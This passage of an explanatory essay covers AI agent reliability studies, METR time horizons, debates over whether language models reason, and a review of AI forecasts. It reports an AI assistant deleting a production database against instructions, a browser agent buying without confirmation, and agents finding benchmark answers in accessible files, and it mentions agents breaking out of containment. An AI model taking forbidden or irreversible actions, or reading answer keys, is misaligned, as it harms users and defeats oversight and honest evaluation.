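The dashboard also gives some support to an objection the researchers discuss in an appendix, that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. The four agents with accuracy above 74% have outcome consistencies of 0.81 to 0.87, while the ten with accuracy between 27% and 72% have consistencies of 0.55 to 0.73. The only exception is the weakest agent, which scores 0.80 because failing nearly every task also counts as consistency.

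Rabanser and colleagues accept that the objection holds for a perfect model, which would succeed every time and could always be certain. They reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, that researchers keep devising harder ones, and that two models with the same accuracy can differ as A and B do. The reply is right, but the objection also partly holds for imperfect models, because high accuracy guarantees some consistency. An agent with accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Accuracy sets no such minimum for robustness to a reworded instruction. It also doesn't limit how severe failures are, so an agent that fails only once in a hundred tasks may delete a database when it does.

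A second objection is that reliability in this sense is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but useless. The researchers agree, and suggest that users ignore scores that don't suit their purpose. The objection also applies to their own average, because a third of the consistency score depends on whether an agent takes the same path each time. An agent that reaches the right answer by two different routes scores lower, even though many users wouldn't mind the difference.

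The evidence is also narrow. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The team used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop) for each benchmark, and professional ones such as Claude Code might give different results. A language model judged whether the agents broke rules, and it may have made mistakes. Even without these problems, the study would be too small to measure how often rare disasters happen. If an agent committed no severe violations in 130 attempts (26 tasks with five runs each), its true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. American aviation regulators, by comparison, aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

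The scoring has needed repairs. In the preprint, a faulty formula gave zero to every task on which an agent's five runs did not all succeed or all fail, so four successes out of five scored the same as two or three. Four readers noticed, and the team corrected it. The new formula is slightly generous, because an agent with a random 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0. Princeton also reports that agents had been able to find GAIA's answers, either in a file they could open or on websites with copies of the benchmark. A missing software component had also made them fail every task that involved an Excel file. After fixing these problems in the final version, the team still found that reliability lagged behind accuracy.

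The study includes no models from autumn 2026, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is steadier than earlier models. The evidence on those two is indirect. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave them and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Longer tasks, and how often agents finish them

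METR's time horizon measures an AI agent's capability at a chosen success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to express what AI can do in human terms. For most tasks, METR measures length by paying skilled professionals to do the work and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon refers to the time skilled people need, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

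The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. Those figures put b at about 0.8, and the same curve would reach 90% at nine minutes and 99% at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The half-minute figure therefore only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks when a user needs a higher success rate.

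On this measure, reliability follows capability after a delay. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates and expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If that gap stays the same and horizons double every 3.6 months, agents will reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about nine months after they reach 50%. The delay between 50% and 99% would be nearly two and a half years, if the curve could be trusted that far. For users who need near-certainty, both the critics and the optimists could be right, since agents would be improving fast but still be far from reliable enough.

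By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails at to find where it starts to fail, but it had few long tasks, and for many of those it had only estimates of how long a person would take. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

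Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the time horizons more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

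METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, includes much longer tasks than the original set. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures usually give the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If the week is a 50% horizon, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, these models would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours.

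The update also includes tasks that no program can mark. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Tasks like these take longer to mark and leave more room for disagreement, so a trend is harder to establish.

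They are also closer to ordinary work, which is messier than METR's self-contained problems. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon on Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

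Naam's comparison is rough. He reconstructed one set of horizons from a general index of capability rather than using measurements by METR. Some of the tasks employees set may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. Even if he has overstated the gap tenfold, the horizons inside the companies would be less than a third of what the benchmark suggests, and a manager who expected "a week's work" in the office would be badly misled.

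### Failures in use, and what human review changes

In 2025 an AI assistant from Replit, a company whose tools write and run software, deleted a live production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without first getting the user's confirmation, as it was supposed to. Rabanser and colleagues cite both as cases of agents that seemed capable in internal tests but failed once people used them.

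In an accuracy score, the deletion would count as one failed task, no worse than a misnamed folder. An instruction is just more text to a language model. It makes a forbidden command less likely but not impossible, so it shouldn't be treated as a safeguard. Software that blocks the command, or holds it until a person approves it, works however the model behaves. A backup limits the damage if both the instruction and the software fail.

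How reliable an agent must be therefore depends on whether someone checks its output before it takes effect. A programmer usually reads and tests an assistant's code before using it, and the researchers think this is why coding assistants spread widely despite their faults. When a customer-service agent issues refunds, nobody catches its mistakes, and the company using it may be held responsible for them. In the lawsuit over its chatbot's fare advice, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

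Review takes time, and how much depends on the agent's reliability. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand, and an agent that gets 90 right. If checking a result takes 15 minutes and catches every fault, the team spends 25 hours checking and 10 hours redoing the failures, for a total of 35 hours instead of 100. With agent B, once the team knows which ten tasks it always fails, they can do those by hand in 10 hours and check nothing else. An agent like A could save some of that checking time if it reported low confidence on the runs that went wrong, because the team could check only those. With discrimination at 0.54, they would still have to check almost everything.

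Reviewers also miss things, as the lawyers who filed invented citations did. If they catch eight of ten faults, two still get through, and an agent that is nearly always right gives them little practice at spotting errors. Reviewing afterwards doesn't help with a deleted database or a completed payment, so a person has to approve any irreversible action before the agent takes it.

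## Do language models reason, or only imitate reasoning?

Bender and Marcus both attribute the failures of chatbots and agents to the nature of language models, not to how well labs build them. If either is right, better engineering will change which failures occur but won't eliminate them. Whether language models reason depends largely on what "reasoning" means. A modest, testable definition is reaching an answer by steps that follow from one another, on a problem whose answer the system has not seen.

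### Two arguments in principle

The argument from meaning is best known from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, which depend on what speakers intend and on the world they are talking about.
2. A language model trains only on forms.
3. Nothing can learn the meanings from the forms alone.
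4. The model therefore has no access to meaning, and readers supply whatever sense they find in its output.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that form alone is not enough. Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, had defended that claim in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which messages tend to follow which, until it can impersonate one of the islanders. Then a bear chases the other islander, who asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it cannot give useful advice.

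Today's models fit this picture less well than those of 2021, because they are now also trained with rewards for right answers in code and mathematics. These rewards carry information about whether a text is correct, not just about how people write. Bender still describes a language model as a model of how word forms are distributed, and suggests that testers read "reasoning" into its output.

Marcus argues from the way neural networks generalise:

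1. A neural network copes with new cases that resemble its training examples but tends to break down on cases that don't.
2. A large language model is such a network. More text and more weights enlarge the range of familiar cases without changing how the network treats unfamiliar ones.
3. The world keeps producing unfamiliar cases, so scaling will not make the model generally intelligent or dependable.

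Marcus therefore calls for neurosymbolic AI, whose rules contain variables. The rule that his 1998 network failed to learn, "return whatever number you receive", holds for every number, including those that never appeared in training. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he also cites a 1999 experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that the standard networks of the time could not. In *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, he cites tests by Apple researchers in which changing only the names in a problem could alter results by about 10%.

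Marcus's argument is easier to test than Bender's because he predicts that language models will fail on unfamiliar problems. But outsiders can't easily tell which problems are unfamiliar, because labs keep their training data secret. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus admits that when a bigger model does better, nobody outside the lab can tell whether it really improved or was trained on that particular problem.

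### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple tried to avoid this problem by using puzzles that can be made harder without changing their rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four of these puzzles. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

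| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where the collapse began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents, leaving no actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
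| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern | 4 to 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1, depending on its settings |

On the easiest versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on the moderately hard versions, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving a model the solution algorithm, so that it only had to follow the steps, made no difference on the two puzzles where the team tried it.

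Claude 3.7 Sonnet also performed unevenly across puzzles, making around 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. Worse performance on puzzles with fewer solutions online is what we would expect if Marcus is right. They concluded that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

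### Which objections stood

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Anthropic's Claude wrote. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an error-ridden joke. It did begin as a joke, and a later version corrects some of its arithmetic. But Apple could not answer one of its objections. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat for three, which made them unsolvable, yet models scored zero for not solving them.

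Apple's revised paper drops these cases but points out that the models were already failing at three pairs. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. They found that the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

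Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. A model writes about ten tokens (fragments of text) for each Hanoi move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out puzzles with more than about 12 disks. Apple dropped those puzzles too. But the models failed at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that this is well within the limit. He suggests that models cut long answers short anyway, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That can't be the main explanation, because the first wrong move with eight disks typically came about 40 moves in. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still had trouble at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), another Hanoi experiment, found no answers cut off for length.

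Small slips explain more of the failures. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will complete the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and about 0.003% with ten. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a steady error rate looks like a sudden collapse on a chart. But slips don't explain why models failed at the fourth move of River Crossing, or why they wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder.

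Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran few trials. Marcus called this a "huge win for neurosymbolic AI", since code is symbolic. He and the Apple team added that the algorithm is widely available online, so a model can reproduce it from memory without understanding the puzzle. They were right that the test was therefore weak evidence that models reason.

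The sceptics had a weaker answer to critics who pointed out that many people also fail at eight disks. Marcus accepted this, but replied that we build computers to avoid such errors. That is a good reason not to trust a language model with a long calculation, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't reason. A person who loses their place at move 150 may still be reasoning. Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's lead authors, instead based the case on the models' failure to do better when given the algorithm.

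So the failures were real for the models of early 2025. The inference to a fundamental barrier has fared worse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had small models without special reasoning training solve the tower with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asks for one move at a time, in separate calls to a model, and discards answers with signs of trouble, such as a faulty format. It keeps asking until one answer leads every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, then

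chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right and the winning answer needs a lead of three votes, the system would finish the million moves without an error about a third of the time. A lead of four raises that to about 99%. The formula treats the votes as independent. The researchers also decided in advance what counted as a step, so the models were carrying out a procedure rather than planning one. Still, Apple had found them unable to carry out a procedure.

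Better models also handle harder problems on their own before failing. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. On the harder kinds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some other models typically failed between the first and third levels, while GPT-5 Pro reached the fifth or sixth on most, though it also collapsed eventually. The same month, Marcus declared in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the Apple paper had been vindicated.

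### What models solved in 2026

Apple's puzzles had known solutions, but during 2026 models began to solve problems that nobody had solved. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI model in May disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and in October it released a much broader set. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The program Lean checked that proof step by step.

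One of the August results concerns Ramsey numbers. Any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers, but a group of five may include neither. The general version allows more kinds of relationship. It represents people as points and joins every pair with a line in one of k colours, one for each kind of relationship. The Ramsey number is the fewest points that guarantee a triangle with all three sides the same colour, which is 6 for two colours and 17 for three. OpenAI's model proved that this number grows superexponentially, so it eventually exceeds 10ᵏ, 1,000ᵏ and every other fixed number raised to the power k.

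Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had not necessarily expected to see the problem settled in his lifetime. The result rules out the idea that models can only reproduce answers they have seen, because this problem had no known answer. It also means that a software engineer's description of language models as "decent solvers of already solved problems", which Marcus quoted approvingly in 2025, is now false.

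Models may be much better at some kinds of mathematics than others. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observes that most of the famous successes up to August were counterexamples, in which the model constructed an object that a conjecture had ruled out. He adds that models can also prove difficult statements, but that if they were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, they are fast enough that they would already have produced a great many results. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model correctly answered six or seven of ten research-level questions set in June.

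Games test reasoning without relying on mathematical training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games with no instructions or language. A player must work out what each action does, guess the goal, and reach it. People can solve all of the games. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and ARC Prize's *Results* reports that it scored 100% on an adapted setup.

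The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model writes for itself, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from turn to turn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them, but not software built around the benchmark. On that view the near-perfect scores are legitimate, though the lower ones still matter to anyone whose software doesn't preserve a model's reasoning.

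In its adapted runs at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure, because a program that tries everything wastes moves. The model also invented a shorthand for the games' rules and objects, writing "Retract10 to2", for instance, to record a planned change to one mechanism.

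These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that networks break down on unfamiliar cases. The model had to work out rules that nobody had told it, in games held back from the public. OpenAI may well have trained its models on similar games, and Marcus could say that this only widened the range of cases familiar to them. But if the held-back games count as familiar, no one can use the argument to predict which new problems a model will fail.

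### Replies left to the sceptics

Marcus's main reply is that mathematics is special. He calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026). But he stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing like them. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, an impressive feat that led to little else.

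Automatic checking helps in training and lets a model discard its mistakes, but a proof checker only rejects bad steps, so something else has to come up with good ones. The reply therefore limits where models reason well, but it doesn't show that they only imitate reasoning. That limit is well supported, for example by the expert reviewers who rejected AI-written research papers and by the mostly poor test designs that METR got from its models. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, since a chess computer couldn't also write software or hold a conversation.

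In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate for its October results. Knowing the failure rate would show how far to rely on the model. But even a high failure rate would not mean that a correct long proof was a lucky guess, because a long proof can go wrong in far too many ways to be right by chance.

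A related reply is that tools deserve some of the credit. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue for combining networks with symbolic systems. Today's strongest products do this, and Marcus deserves credit for long insisting on it. Yet *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* points out that people also do mathematics by writing symbols down and working through simpler steps, and few would say that the written symbols did the reasoning. In the hybrids that succeeded, a network also often writes the symbolic part. In a separate setup, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra execute code, and for a maze game it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict moving guards. Nobody had given it those rules. Its 99.9% score came from the setup without code execution, so tools can't explain it.

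The remaining reply, that solving problems is not understanding them, contains two claims. Bender's claim is about the model itself. If meaning requires a speaker's intentions and a connection to the world, then no proof or game score can show that a model has it, and none of the results of 2026 affects her conclusion. But then we can no longer use her conclusion to predict what a model will be unable to do. The octopus was supposed to fail when something new happened, and models now often cope with new problems.

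The other claim is about people's understanding. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far delivered little. It is 250,000 pages long, and Marcus, writing two days after the announcement, knew of no new technique or concept that anyone had drawn from it. Mathematicians can still gain understanding from it by finding a shorter proof or a method they can use elsewhere, whether or not Claude understood what it wrote.

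## Was AI progress oversold? What the forecasts show

If the industry oversold AI, people who believed it should have predicted more progress by now than has happened. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and concluded the opposite. He compared predictions from AI experts, company leaders, the general public, himself, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. The experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

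### What forecasters expected

Many of these forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. One round in August and September 2025 surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Todd joined the panel that August.

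| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with answers a machine can check), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
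| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster underestimated progress by even more. Revenue also exceeded the projection in *AI 2027*, the rapid-takeoff scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

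The time horizon, the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate, shows how forecasters went wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. The horizon would have had to double about every seven months to reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. This exceeded only the public's median forecast, but more than seven months of the year remained. Todd had forecast six hours and in October thought that was on track.

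Todd gives two reasons why some of his forecasts underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks negligible on a chart.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. He dates the first such solution to September 2026, 28 years earlier. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts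 dozens of open problems solved within a few months, by AI alone or by people relying heavily on it.

LEAP's experts were less far off. In 2025 they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Neither forecast ruled out an early success, since someone with a median of 2054 may still think 2026 is possible. Todd's forecast is easier to score because he gave only a 7% chance by December 2027. It scores 0.14 on the Brier scale used earlier for agents' confidence, where 1 is perfect. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.75.

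### What the companies' leaders predicted

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known of these predictions on 10 March 2025. He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. Programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

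The first deadline was therefore September 2025, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was wrong by a wide margin. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub.

If he meant Anthropic's code, he was late. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the AI-written share at around 50% seven months after the prediction, counting only lines that had gone into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. In January 2026, Nolan reports, an Anthropic spokesperson gave a company-wide figure of 70% to 90%. By March, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) said the prediction might well have become true of all new code. Its writer had saved the prediction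 expecting to laugh at it.

Amodei's account of how the prediction turned out is more troubling than the delay. In autumn 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and he narrowed this to "many teams" only when his interviewer pressed him. Redwood Research concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in his offhand statements, even on simple matters of fact.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of what AI contributes, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. METR (2026) points out that Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its research from AI at "well short of" twofold when AI was writing most of its code.

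In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" and have a real effect on how much companies produce, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). Agents did join the workforce, at least in programming, but they didn't have a real effect on output if AI was helping with only 5.7% of work tasks by December. Strictly speaking, neither this prediction nor Amodei's twelve-month one can turn out false, because both say only what "may" happen. But listeners tend to overlook the "may", and a chief executive who makes such a statement presumably wants to raise their expectations.

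Elon Musk's prediction failed outright. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In the spring of 2026, after that end-of-2025 deadline had passed, the leading models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's games, all of which people can solve. During 2025 Musk predicted that digital superintelligence, by which he meant AI smarter than any human at anything, would arrive that year or "next year for sure". The deadline for that prediction is the end of 2026, less than four weeks away.

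Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction about Anthropic's code fits that rule. But the rule allows much longer delays for longer forecasts. Musk's first forecast was for about 20 months ahead, so the same threefold allowance would give him until 2029.

Anthropic's most important forecast cannot yet be judged. In 2025 the company said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as including the almost complete automation of AI research, and predicts that the forecast will fail. In 2026 AI sped up research by well under a factor of two, which suggests that it still had a long way to go.

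### How the sceptics did

Marcus has put more of his views into dated predictions than most critics have. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) was highly confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people in every area, would not arrive that year, and it didn't. He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. One task is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The LessWrong writer jessicata, who collects and scores AI predictions every year, judged him correct.

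These successes came partly from denying extreme claims. Anybody who predicts each January that AGI won't arrive by December will be right every year until it does. Other predictions were too vague to be proved wrong, because they gave no number and both sides could claim to have been right. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* turned some of them into forecasting questions, including whether AI profits would stay "modest" and whether companies' adoption of AI would be "tentative".

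Marcus also reviewed his seven predictions for 2024 and found all of them "pretty much right on the money". He allowed one possible exception, OpenAI's o3, which the company had announced that December but not yet released. That exception mattered more than the seven successes, because o3 was one of the first reasoning models, and the faster progress that so many forecasters failed to anticipate came largely from models of that kind.

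Marcus's worst miss was in mathematics, as it was for nearly everyone. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted AI's mathematical breakthroughs, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus's *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* had also rejected the idea that AI would do Nobel-level science the following year. He may yet be right about laboratory science, but the proofs of 2026 undercut his reasons, which were that AI lacked a firm grasp of sound logic and originality and couldn't reliably solve river-crossing puzzles.

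Some sceptics admit that their forecasts were wrong. In 2023 jessicata expected that in 2025 models would still fail at some easy word puzzle, such as writing 20 words with a set pattern of repetitions, and later marked this "False; I underestimated LLM progress". In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains that others play a "neverending shell game". He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted certain events as a reason to panic, including AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. Once these things happened, he says, people claimed that nobody had ever doubted they would happen and named a new test. The complaint applies equally to Amodei, who called a missed forecast "absolutely true".

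### Does the result depend on the questions?

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and a different selection could have led him to a different answer. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026. It found only one correct, the prediction that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

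The four failed predictions were Amodei's, Altman's, Musk's and Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists then kept growing. Five verdicts are a very small sample, and the site picks predictions for their boldness. jessicata found that predictions about 2025 had mostly been too optimistic about AI, but warned that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to be those who expect the most progress.

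In a fairer test, the questions are fixed in advance and everyone answers the same ones. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament like this in 2022 and later scored 38 of the questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Todd did not help choose those questions, so this is better evidence for his conclusion than his own list.

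But "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI scored forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Several months after they answered, Todd forecast only 32% for a date a full year later. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, they expected 88% and the best model reached 80.9%. People who believed in fast progress therefore predicted it quite well, and sometimes expected too much.

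AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress, either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. The recent errors also aren't independent. Mathematics, programming and time horizons all improved faster after 2024, so anyone who underestimated that one change would have underestimated progress on all three. A long list of forecasts that AI beat is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that the same people will underestimate it again.

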